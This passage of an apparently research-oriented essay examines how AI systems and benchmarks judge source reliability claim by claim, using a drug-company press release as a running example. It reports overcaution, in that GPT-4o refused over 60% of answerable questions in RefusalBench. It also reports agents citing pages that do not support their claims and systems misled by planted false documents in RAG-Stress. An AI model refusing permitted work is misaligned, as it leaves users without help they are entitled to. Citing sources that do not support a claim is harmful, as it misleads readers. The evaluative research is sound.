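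Children generalized more broadly from incompetence than from expertise. When one woman called dogs cats and another made only neutral remarks, the children avoided the first woman on both dogs and objects. Koenig and Jaswal point out that an experiment comparing an accurate speaker with an inaccurate one can't show whether children are trusting the first or avoiding the second. The source contrast has the same ambiguity. A contrast of 25 points on the goat pens could mean that a model relies on the better forecaster, or that it discounts the other man on every subject because of his ten mistakes. Comparing each man's endorsement with no endorsement would separate these two effects. Guan collected the ratings needed for that comparison, but the published contrasts combine the effects.

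Plausibility can affect children's beliefs much more than the speaker's expertise does. In *The Roles of Intuition and Informants' Expertise in Children's Epistemic Trust*, Lane and Harris (2015) had 192 children aged three to eight watch experts on animals or on manufactured objects describe strange creatures and devices. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children's belief in the described abilities averaged 1.87 when the expert's field matched the subject and 1.73 when it did not. Belief averaged 2.16 for ordinary abilities and 1.44 for outlandish ones, a difference five times as large. This suggests that the models limited trust by subject more than children do, though the two experiments are too different for a close comparison.

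### A boundary that no user set

Guan's results show that models can, without any instruction, rely heavily on a source's record for one kind of claim and almost ignore it for another. But no user chose where that boundary falls, and it is in the wrong place for many purposes. The doctor in the earlier example needs an agent that relies on a press release for the date of an announcement but not for the claim that a drug is superior. Both claims are about the natural world and use the vocabulary expected of a drug company, so neither distinction Guan found would separate them.

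The experiment also does not show whether a user could move the boundary. The closest test was stating that spirits exist, which on its own closed the gap in only one of the five models that had a clear one. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard their preferences among sources and had little success, but ignoring a source altogether is a different task from trusting it on one subject.

The evidence rests on eight pairs of explanations from one invented village. Natural and spiritual claims also differ in several ways besides subject, including how easily anyone could check them. The models gave numerical ratings, which may not predict the advice they would write. They also did not have to retrieve anything, whereas an agent on the web almost never finds a source's last 20 claims listed beside the correct answers.

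Guan proposes a crossed experiment as the next step. In a village where spirits exist, one forecaster would build a track record on natural causes and another on spiritual causes, and both would then endorse the same claims of each kind. The two kinds of claim would start out equally plausible, each prompt would get several responses, and the model would not have to play a villager. If the two records were equally good, a global reliability score would treat the forecasters identically. A model with claim-specific trust would give each forecaster more weight on his own subject. A model that only discounts talk of spirits would give more weight to the natural-causes forecaster on natural claims and favour neither on spiritual ones.

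The same design would work without spirits. One source could have a good record on what companies announced and another on whether their drugs worked, and both could then make both kinds of claim about a new drug. This would test a distinction agents need, between two kinds of claim that start out about equally believable.

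## Citation benchmarks: what they measure and what they leave out

Guan measured how much a model trusted a source. Developers of search-equipped systems more often measure whether the model cites its sources correctly. A good citation score is easy to mistake for evidence that the model trusts its sources sensibly.

### "According to" the source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition of correct citation. A sentence *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage *P* along with it and an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

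The sentence first has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, so an annotator reads it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release supports this sentence, even though the reader has to subtract one date from the other to get his age.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of the definition. They assumed the source was a suitable reference and suggested that other metrics could measure its quality.

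The test includes the words "according to", but the answer can omit them. An annotator can agree that, according to the press release about the arthritis drug, the newer medicine outperformed the older one, while the doctor reads the same claim without the attribution. The doctor then receives a truth use of the release, although the annotator approved only a non-truth use.

### A perfect score for a sales pitch

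Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this kind of check in a benchmark called ALCE. A program splits each answer into sentences, and a model trained to recognise entailment judges whether each sentence follows from the passages it cites. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) gives plain definitions of the two resulting scores. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that follow from their cited passages, and citation precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentences. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, as in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024):

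F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The automatic judge agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% of the time on precision. It can't detect partial support, so the annotators had accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant.

Suppose that two agents answer the doctor's question about switching medicines. Both have the press release and an entry in a public trial register.

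| Blunt answer | Cites | Careful answer | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer drug outperformed her current medicine in a trial. | Release | The maker says that the newer drug outperformed her current medicine in a trial. | Release |
| The trial enrolled 600 people. | Release, register | The trial enrolled 600 people. | Release, register |
| Some patients had liver damage. | Release | Some patients had liver damage. | Release |
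| Patients should switch without delay. | Release | A search found no published report of the trial. | None |

All four sentences of the blunt answer follow from the passages they cite, and all five citations help support them, so recall, precision and F1 are 100%. But the answer presents the maker's efficacy claim as fact and the maker's sales advice as medical advice.

The careful answer has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 75%, because no document supports the sentence about the failed search. Its F1 is about 86%. The answer could score lower if the retriever had split the release and the excerpt did not name the company. The cited passage would then not support the words "the maker says", and recall would fall to 50%, precision to 75% and F1 to 60%.

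ALCE also compares the content of answers with known correct answers. This comparison would expose a false efficacy claim if someone already had the right answer, but the doctor is asking because she doesn't have it.

### Recent scores

Many systems do badly even on the narrow question of support, as Seo and colleagues found in their audit of search-equipped models.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B had a citation recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% on ALCE. When a much smaller model replaced the citations in Llama's answers with new ones, precision rose and recall fell, leaving the F1 score almost unchanged (59.7% before, 59.8% after). A citation can therefore be correct even if the model that added it didn't write the sentence. Readers can use the citation to find support for the sentence, but not to determine what the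 writer relied on.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when their documents can't support an answer. It took questions that models could answer from the supplied text and introduced a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. The model had to decline and identify the type of flaw if it was serious, but answer anyway if it was slight.

With a single document, the best of the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4, refused correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate was only 36.1%, and the best score was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered, which is an extreme case of general scepticism. All these models are much older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

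None of the six types of flaw in *RefusalBench* concerns who wrote a document or why. The press release names both medicines and clearly states which did better, so it would count as sound evidence.

### Scoring the citation and the website separately

Research agents search the web and write long reports. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores these reports in several ways, three of which concern sources.

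The citation integrity score is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that have a citation and the degree to which the cited pages support those claims. An agent therefore can't make up for unsupported claims by adding citations.

To score domain authority, a model rates each cited website from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media 3 or less. The report's score is the average rating of the sites it cites.

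The factuality score doesn't use the report's own citations. Instead, a model picks out 30 important claims and searches the web for evidence for and against each one. It uses neutral queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%".

These are the average scores out of 100 for three agents on three sets of questions:

| Agent | Citation integrity | Domain authority | Factuality |
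|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, using GPT-5 | 15.9 | 85.1 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 3.4 | 55.1 |

The GPT-5 agent attached citations to at least three-quarters of its claims and mostly chose reputable sites, but the cited pages seldom supported what it wrote, and it had the lowest factuality score of the three agents. Because the agents differ in many ways, this comparison can't establish that citing reputable sites makes a report less accurate. But an evaluator who looked only at the websites would have ranked the agents wrongly.

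The other two agents rarely cited anything, which probably explains their low authority scores. Even the worst website gets 1 out of 10, so an average below 10 out of 100 is possible only if reports without citations count as zero. The score also depends on which model judges the reports. On one set of questions, the Smolagents agent scored 9 for domain authority with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2.

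Ben Avraham and colleagues showed that citation checks can miss falsehoods. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and found a web page supporting each claim. They started with the true claims and gradually replaced them with the false ones. A metric that only compared claims with the cited pages stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell nearly in proportion to the number of false claims.

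The researchers did not use these pairs to test domain ratings, but the pairs show why one rating per website is not enough. The page supporting the false claim that cracking your knuckles can wear away cartilage is on the US National Institutes of Health website. That site would rate 9 or 10 because it belongs to a government agency, but it also hosts many papers that the agency did not write. The page supporting the claim that the moon landings were staged is on *Time* magazine's site, and *Time* was presumably describing a conspiracy theory. If so, the claim passed the citation check even though it left out the attribution to conspiracy theorists.

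One of the true claims, that a Google search uses about 0.0003 kilowatt-hours of energy, comes from Google. Google probably knows the figure better than anyone, but it benefits if people think the figure is low. A single rating for Google's website would apply equally to this claim, the address of its headquarters and its opinion of rival search engines.

The same claim can also get a different rating depending on who publishes it. The arthritis drug's maker would probably get 4 to 6 as a commercial site, but if a newspaper reprinted its press release word for word, every claim in it would get 7 or 8.

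A factuality score avoids some of these problems because it relies on independent evidence, but a new drug may not have any yet. A neutral search could return twenty copies of the press release, and the evaluator would have to recognise that they all come from one source.

### Telling a model to believe its documents

Telling a system to stick to its documents can raise its citation scores. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) measured how often this instruction makes a system give up a correct answer.

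They first asked each system questions without documents and noted which ones it got right. They then supplied documents with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft instruction was to prefer the system's own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The misleading rate is the share of a system's initially correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer.

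A system that gives the planted answer passes a citation check, because the answer follows from the document.

Across fifteen systems and three sets of general questions, the misleading rate was on average 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher with the strict instruction. The researchers also used questions from US medical licensing exams, with these results for some of the systems:

| System | Misled under the strict instruction | Misled under the soft instruction |
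|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Search-R1 | 52.6% | 43.8% |

The strict instruction brought little benefit. When the documents were accurate, the two instructions led to almost the same average accuracy on trivia questions. In a separate test of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, Zhou and colleagues found that accurate documents corrected 70% to 73% of the mistakes the models had made without documents, under either instruction. But the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 points for Qwen. For these two models, the soft instruction produced something close to selective discounting, since they were misled less often by false documents and apparently benefited just as much from accurate ones.

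This probably would not help much with the press release. The soft instruction works when a document contradicts something the model learned in training, and the training data can't have included a trial result that a company announced last week.

The systems also responded to the position of a false statement, which has nothing to do with its credibility. Under the strict instruction, a false statement in the trivia documents misled them 37.0% of the time when it came at the end of the passage and 30.3% of the time when it came in the middle.

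Both instructions apply to everything in all the documents. *RAG-Stress* does not test an instruction to rely on a document for only some of its claims.

### Authors' names and citations

Information about a document's author can affect whether a model cites the document. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 questions with ten documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, then switched the labels.

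In one comparison, people had written all the documents, so only the labels differed. The table shows citation precision (the share of cited documents that contained the answer) on questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Answer labelled human, other documents labelled AI | Answer labelled AI, other documents labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% |
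| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% |

The models cited the right document more accurately when it had the human label. This difference persisted, but was usually smaller, when Abolghasemi and colleagues replaced the word "human" with invented personal names. With those names, the difference in precision for GPT-4 was 2.8 points.

The question here was which document contained the answer. A byline has no bearing on that, though a reader might reasonably trust a human author more than a language model. The labels also affected the answers much less than the citations. GPT-4's answers matched the known answer 78.4% of the time with one set of labels and 79.4% with the other. The labels could thus change which documents an answer appeared to be based on while barely changing the answer. These three models are old, and a newer one might behave differently.

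### "The drug works" and "the company says the drug works"

Citing a company's press release for "The drug works" is a truth use, for which the release is weak evidence. Adding the attribution "The company says" makes it a non-truth use, for which the release is nearly conclusive. The attributed claim is not a disguised truth use, because it would still be true if the drug didn't work.

Attributing the claim to the company helps the doctor if she knows how to weigh a company's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts at even odds that the newer drug is better, and trusts the agent enough that an unattributed statement would make her 95% confident. If the agent attributes the claim to the company, she instead applies the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example and ends up 75% confident.

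But the doctor asked whether the drug is better, and "the company says so" does not answer her question. The agent has read the release and may have looked for the trial, so it probably knows more than she does about how far to trust the company's claim. If it leaves that out, she has to judge the claim without that information. It would help more to write, "The company says the drug works better, but it has given no absolute figures, and I found no published trial report."

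Attribution can also be too vague or used too often to be useful. "According to one source" doesn't help the doctor judge how reliable a claim is. If every sentence begins with "according to the company", she can't tell that the number of patients is more certain than the superiority claim.

An answer may also attribute a claim to its source and then treat the claim as fact. For example, "The company says the drug works better, so she should switch" relies on the drug actually working better.

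To attribute a claim properly, a model has to keep what someone said or believes separate from whether it is true. Suzgun and colleagues built the KaBLE benchmark to test this. An early version of their study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), includes questions about what the user believes and what people named James and Mary believe. In the simplest task, the user writes, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found that models answered "no" more often when X was false.

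Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten open-weight models, 1,000 statements and 18 phrasings, including "I was told" and "I read online". Accuracy was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones with "I believe" and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt".

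The models often answered whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. Nguyen and Salim sorted a sample of the models' written reasoning and found that in 43% of it the models mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

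Here, the model's view of the facts distorts its report of what someone said, whereas the agent in the blunt answer makes the opposite mistake and presents the company's claim as fact. An agent that doubts the efficacy claim still has to report correctly that the company made it. The results suggest that a general instruction to verify everything could make such reports less accurate, so it may be safer to record who said what and check whether it is true in separate steps. However, the experiment asked about users' beliefs, not documents, and did not include the leading proprietary models.

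### What a metric for claim-specific authority would add

None of these benchmarks measures whether an answer gives each claim the weight its source deserves. The following proposal is an inference from what they leave out, and nobody has tested it.

The metric would need to record what kind of claim each sentence makes and what the agent uses the claim for. It would then need a judgement of how good the cited source is for that purpose. Experts might never agree on an exact likelihood ratio for a drug company's efficacy claims, but they would probably agree that the press release is better evidence of the number of patients, or of the liver damage, than of the drug's superiority.

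This ordering is enough to compute a simple score. Readers see the answer without its sources and rate how sure they are of each claim. The score is the share of pairs in which they are surer of the claim with the better evidence, with ties counting as half. The release has two clear pairs, because the enrolment and liver damage claims each have better evidence than the superiority claim. If the blunt answer leaves readers equally sure of every claim, it scores 50%, despite its perfect F1. If "the maker says" makes readers less sure of only the superiority claim, the careful answer scores 100%. An answer that puts "reportedly" before every claim would probably also score 50%, so the metric would not reward hedging everything equally.

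The order doesn't show how confident readers should be overall. An answer that left them 99% sure of superiority and 99.9% sure of enrolment would get full marks, even if 99% was too high. Researchers could test for this by waiting for regulators or independent trials to settle the efficacy claims, then checking whether about three-quarters of the claims that answers had left readers 75% sure of turned out to be true.

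The metric would also have to cover the recommendation, which may not cite anything. Researchers could test whether the efficacy claim still influences the recommendation by comparing runs with and without the claim, leaving the rest of the release in place. Another run with ten copies of the release would show whether repetition made the agent more confident.

A model could still do well on all of this by learning to hedge every efficacy claim, whoever made it. To rule that out, researchers could attribute the same passage to a drug regulator that had reviewed the full trial data. The model's answer should then become much more confident about superiority and only slightly more confident about the number of patients. If confidence rose equally for both claims, the model would be applying a global reliability score. If confidence did not change, the model would be ignoring the source.

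## Systems that score a source separately for each subject

A separate program, instead of the model, can set how much weight each source gets, using the sources' past records or rules that people have written. The model then works within those weights. Researchers in databases and computer security built systems of this kind long before anyone connected a language model to a search engine.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

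Truth discovery is the task of estimating together which answers are right and how reliable each source is, when several websites contradict one another and nobody has the correct answers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that the two estimates depend on each other, because a source is considered reliable if it often gives true answers, and an answer is considered true if reliable sources support it.

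A program starts by giving every source the same weight. It takes a weighted vote on each question and provisionally treats the winning answers as true. It then raises the weight of sources that often gave the winning answers, lowers the weight of the others, and votes again. It repeats these steps until the answers or the weights stop changing.

The survey illustrates this with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the three put Barack Obama's birth in Kenya, so a majority vote gets it wrong. In the survey's table, truth discovery gets the right answer, Hawaii, which only Source 2 gives. But a program could not have worked this out from the table alone. Source 2 is outvoted once, on Obama, and Source 3 is outvoted once, on George Washington. Their patterns of agreement are symmetrical, so a method that uses only agreement between sources cannot favor either one.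 A program that was also given Washington's correct birthplace, Virginia, could break the tie by counting the error against Source 3. The survey reports that even a small set of known answers can improve the results.

Agreement among sources is a poor guide to the truth when most of them are wrong. In one task that the survey cites, 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of 18 systems. Agreement is also misleading when sources copy from one another. Some methods detect copying by looking for shared mistakes, since independent sites seldom make the same unusual error. These methods help little with twenty reprints of a drug company's press release, because nobody yet knows whether its main claim is a mistake.

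### One score for doses, another for comparisons

Most of the methods in the survey assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, but a few do not. One sorts the questions into groups and estimates a source's reliability for each group. Another treats a website as several sources, divided according to the things it describes and the facts it gives about them. The procedure is otherwise the same, but the program keeps a separate weight for each pairing of source and subject. For example, it updates a source's weight on doses only from its answers about doses.

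To see what this gains, suppose, with invented numbers, that source A is right 95% of the time about drug doses and 60% of the time about which of two drugs works better. Sources B and C are right 60% of the time on both subjects. A question has two candidate answers that start out equally likely, the sources make their mistakes independently, and B and C both disagree with A. If *a* is A's reliability, the probability that A's answer is correct is

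(*a* × 0.4 × 0.4) / (*a* × 0.4 × 0.4 + (1 − *a*) × 0.6 × 0.6).

The first term covers the case in which A is right and the other two are wrong, and the second covers the reverse. The result is 0.152 / 0.170, or 0.89, for a dose and 0.096 / 0.240, or 0.40, for a comparison. A program that keeps only A's average reliability, 0.775, gets 0.60 for both.

| Score used for A | A's answer on a dose | A's answer on a comparison |
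|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (0.95 and 0.60) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Averaged score (0.775) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the averaged score, the program chooses the answer that is probably wrong on comparisons. On doses, it still chooses A's answer, but with far too little confidence. If a third source with 60% reliability also disagreed with A about the dose, the program's confidence in A's answer would be about 50% with the averaged score and 85% with the separate score.

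Scoring each subject separately leaves less data for each score. Suppose the program can check 200 of A's statements. A single score based on all of them has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the program divides them among 50 subjects, it has only four for each. A source that is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance of getting all four right and looking perfect. The repeated voting can make this worse, because a source that looks perfect on a subject wins the next votes on that subject, and the program counts those wins as evidence that the source is reliable.

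A common statistical remedy is to start every subject at the source's overall score and adjust it as evidence comes in. For example, the program could count A's average of 0.775 as ten extra observations. Four correct answers out of four would then give a score of 0.84 instead of 1, while 60 out of 100 would give 0.62, close to the actual 0.60. A program can also find the subjects itself. In *FaitCrowd*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2015) estimated people's expertise on each topic from the wording of the questions and the answers collected. They reported significantly fewer errors than the leading methods of the time on two real datasets.

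### Rules written by people

Wikipedia's editors settle similar questions by argument. Their list of perennial sources records their conclusions about frequently discussed outlets and rates some of them differently by subject. *Rolling Stone*, for example, has had one entry for its culture coverage, rated generally reliable, and another for its coverage of politics and society since 2011, rated generally unreliable. Most outlets have a single entry. Editors tend to split one only after enough disputes about an outlet have made a difference between subjects clear, which is sensible when data is sparse.

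Wikipedia's verifiability policy also allows self-published and questionable sources as evidence about themselves, but only if the claim is not unduly self-serving or exceptional and does not concern third parties or events unrelated to the source. The source's authenticity must not be in reasonable doubt, and the article must not rest mainly on such sources.

These conditions sort the claims in the press release about the arthritis drug fairly well. An editor could cite it for the fact that the company announced a trial result on 3 March, but not for the claim of superiority, which is self-serving and concerns a rival's product. The admission of liver damage is not self-serving, but an editor following Wikipedia's separate guideline for medical claims would prefer review articles and clinical guidelines to any company's statement. A program would struggle to apply some of these rules, since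 whether a claim is "unduly self-serving" is a matter of judgement.

Computer security has a more formal rule. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham introduced what became known as BAN logic, after their initials, in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989). They used it to analyse protocols by which computers on a network establish whom they are communicating with. Let *P* and *Q* be two computers and *X* a statement. In simplified form, *P* comes to believe *X* in these steps:

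1. If *P* receives *X* encrypted with a key that it believes only *P* and *Q* share, then *P* believes that *Q* once said *X*.
2. If *P* also believes that *X* is fresh, and not a replay of an old message, then *P* believes that *Q* believes *X*.
3. If *P* also believes that *Q* controls *X*, then *P* believes *X*.

The last step is the jurisdiction rule. "Controls" means that *Q* is an authority on *X* in particular, so *P* might believe a server about which encryption keys to use but not about anything else. Without jurisdiction, even an authenticated message shows *P* only what *Q* believes.

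An agent could handle the press release in much the same way. It would confirm that the release came from the company, check that the company had not withdrawn it, and then ask whether the company controls the claim, since a company controls what it announces but not whether its drug works. The agent should also be more cautious at the second step, where the logic assumes that *Q* believes whatever it has recently said. This assumption is reasonable for a correctly programmed server but less so for a press office.

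BAN logic takes the statements about jurisdiction as given. In *A Critique of the Burrows, Abadi and Needham Logic* (1990), Dan Nessett described a protocol that revealed its secret key and still passed the analysis. Burrows, Abadi and Needham replied that the proof depended on an assumption that was plainly false for that protocol. The logic also has no degrees of belief, so it suits a lease, which determines the rent, better than a company's count of the patients in its trial, which is good evidence but not conclusive.

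### Fixed weights in retrieval systems

Recent retrieval systems have mostly adopted the simplest version of these ideas, a global reliability score.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied truth discovery to RAG. Before deployment, the system generates test questions and has a model answer each one using documents from each source in turn. It then estimates the sources' reliability by repeated voting. For a real question, it checks the sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, stops once it has found enough with relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote. With models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, this method beat ordinary RAG when the sources differed in reliability.

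This system gives each source the same authority for every claim. The main experiments could not have revealed any harm from this, because Hwang and colleagues used simulated sources, each with a fixed chance of being right across all questions.

A program can also assign weights by type of source, without estimating them from data. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases its weights on the document's web address. In both papers, the researchers chose the weights by judgement.

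| Source | Weight in the reranking system | Weight in MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0.95 | Depends on the address |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Wikipedia | No category of its own | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Company press release | 0.70, as an organisation's report | 0.50, on a ".com" address |
| Forum or other user content | 0.40 | 0.20 |

MIRAGE trusts Wikipedia more than a government agency, although Wikipedia's own policy tells editors not to cite Wikipedia articles as sources.

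Neither set of weights varies with the claim, so the best source can rank below a worse one. Suppose someone asks what the drug company announced on 3 March. The press release scores 0.80 for similarity, and a journal article about the same drug scores 0.62 (both scores are invented). The reranking system's weights change these scores to 0.56 for the release and 0.59 for the article, so the article ranks first, although the release is the announcement itself.

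Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights with ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained deliberately misleading claims. The weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%. They had less effect on the misleading documents, which took up an average of 1.6 of the top five places without the weights and 1.4 with them. For two questions, more misleading documents appeared with the weights than without. All ten misleading documents had accurate labels, such as "AI-generated". When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of more credible sources, the weights were less effective at keeping them out.

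An optional step in the same system raises a document's weight if the documents most similar to it come from credible sources. This could raise the weight of a misleading page that closely imitates official guidance. For example, an AI-generated page starts at 0.30, but if its three nearest neighbours are government pages with a similarity of 0.8, its weight rises to about 0.52, slightly above the starting weight of a blog. The researchers found that the step made little difference on this small collection.

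In MIRAGE, the weight for the website is only part of a claim's score:

score = ln(1 + *n*) + 0.5 × (website's weight) + 0.3 × (similarity to the question),

where *n* is the number of claims in other retrieved passages that support this one. Moving from the least trusted type of website to the most trusted adds 0.35, while the first supporting claim adds 0.69. Eletter and colleagues chose these numbers so that agreement would outweigh reputation. The score therefore does differ between two claims on the same page, but only because one has more support, and a reprint of the press release would count as support. The researchers acknowledge that misinformation repeated across several sources may look trustworthy.

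An allowlist gives sources a binary weight, either accepting or excluding them. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers. Human annotators judged each claim using only pages from 1,397 approved domains. The list covers official bodies, universities, news organisations and sites that Wikipedia cites. It also includes companies, because the researchers reason that stock exchange rules govern publicly listed companies' statements about their own products and announcements.

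That is a good reason to believe a company about its own announcements, but the list approves domains regardless of the claim. One question is whether Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has recognised the effectiveness of Cleverin, a product sold as a disinfectant. The list allows any company page on a "co.jp" address as evidence, including one from the maker. The annotators may have partly corrected for this. Within the largest group of approved domains, government pages made up 30% of the candidates but 38% of the pages the annotators relied on, while the share of "co.jp" pages fell from 35% to 32%.

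### When the right source depends on the question

Weighted voting assumes that a question has one answer for everybody, which is often false in transplant care. For *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres, along with 1,115 questions from real patients. Qwen3 32B answered each question separately from every relevant handbook, then compared the answers in pairs.

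In most pairs, at least one of the handbooks did not address the question. In 12.9% of the 1.2 million pairs where both did, the answers differed in a way that could change what a patient does, such as starting exercise at six weeks or at eight to twelve. In fewer than 0.1%, the answers contradicted each other outright. Depending on the organ, between 30% and 56% of the questions had at least one pair that disagreed. The exact rates are uncertain because the comparisons matched human judgement less well for these practical differences than for outright contradictions.

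Li and colleagues measured disagreement among the handbooks without treating any of them as authoritative, so their audit does not show which answer a patient should get. But for many of these questions, the right source seems fairly clear. A patient who asks when she may exercise needs the advice of the centre treating her, which knows her operation and will manage any complications. A system that took a vote among all the handbooks could give her a schedule that her own doctors do not use. In the terms of BAN logic, each centre controls its own instructions to patients, though not the medical facts behind them.

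DrugAudit, a benchmark of 3,772 questions about medicines, comes closer to claim-specific authority. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew each question from one or more named databases and scored answers partly on whether they cited an acceptable source. The acceptable sources depend on the question. If a question is based on PharmGKB, a database about genes and drug response, the answer may cite PharmGKB itself, a journal article or the clinical guidelines that PharmGKB draws on.

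A second score in the same benchmark rates each citation by its type of source, regardless of the question. Regulators' records and journal articles get 1.0, curated databases get 0.7, and secondary collections get 0.5. The FDA's database of adverse event reports gets 1.0. It is an excellent source on how many reports the agency has received, but anyone can file a report, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm. LiverTox, a government website where experts review the evidence on drugs and liver injury, gets 0.5, though it is probably the better source for a doctor who wants to know whether a drug damages the liver.

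The results also show how easily a model can do well on fixed weights. Wang and colleagues' DrugClaw system, which mainly searches a closed set of 57 drug information resources, had the highest average weight, 0.918. GPT-5 mini with no search tools came second, at 0.817. It cited prestigious sources from memory, but its answers earned only 27% of the available marks for correctness.

Even the list of acceptable sources contains a doubtful match, because the benchmark also accepts the adverse event database for questions based on SIDER, which collects side effects from drug labels and similar documents. A label lists the side effects that the manufacturer and regulator agreed to include, while the database records what people reported. When the researchers removed all such substitutions, DrugClaw's overall score fell only from 0.632 to 0.620. The choice therefore hardly affected the comparison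 between systems, though it would matter more to someone relying on a single answer.

### Withholding the document

Once a program decides that a source has no authority on a claim, it has to keep the answer from relying on that source for that claim. A written warning often fails, so it is safer to enforce the limit outside the model that writes the answer.

The simplest approach is to withhold a document before the model reads it. MIRAGE builds a graph of which claims in the retrieved documents support or contradict one another and discards the least consistent claims. If more than 98% of the remaining links are contradictions, or the remaining claims come from fewer than two websites, MIRAGE withholds all the retrieved text and the model answers from memory.

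Eletter and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions that call for long answers, and corrupted either half or all of the retrieved passages. These are the average factuality scores for GPT-4o mini:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half corrupted | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All corrupted | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The model scored 75.9 without retrieval, so when every passage was corrupt, withholding them mainly returned it to what it already knew. In the main test, the gate blocked every fully corrupted set, but also 13% of the accurate sets and 51% of the mixed ones. Answering from memory also doesn't help with a drug that came onto the market after the model was trained.

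A claim-specific version would withhold the press release only when the question is whether the drug is better. The release could not then influence the model's answer unless a news site had reprinted it. But the program has to classify the question before it can determine which facts the answer will need, so when a doctor asks about switching medicines, it might also withhold the release's admission about liver damage.

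### Extracting only the permitted fields

A system can keep the useful parts of a document by having one model read it and pass selected facts to another. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design for the first step, selecting the facts. A model reads a document and proposes statements, each with a type, a value and a supporting quotation. A program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the document, then looks up whether that kind of document may make that type of statement, and accepts or rejects the statement on that basis. A document's authority therefore varies with the type of statement, but only as a yes or no, without degrees.

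For the press release, the permitted types might be the company's name, the date, the trial's registration number and the number of patients. The model that writes the answer would receive only these four facts. The types need to be narrow because if the list included the headline, it would probably contain the claim of superiority.

The designer can also make the list too narrow. In Handschuh and colleagues' example program, the document is a contract that says Swiss law governs it. The program permits contracts to establish only the customer and the provider, so it would reject the statement about Swiss law, even though a contract is usually the best source on which law the parties chose.

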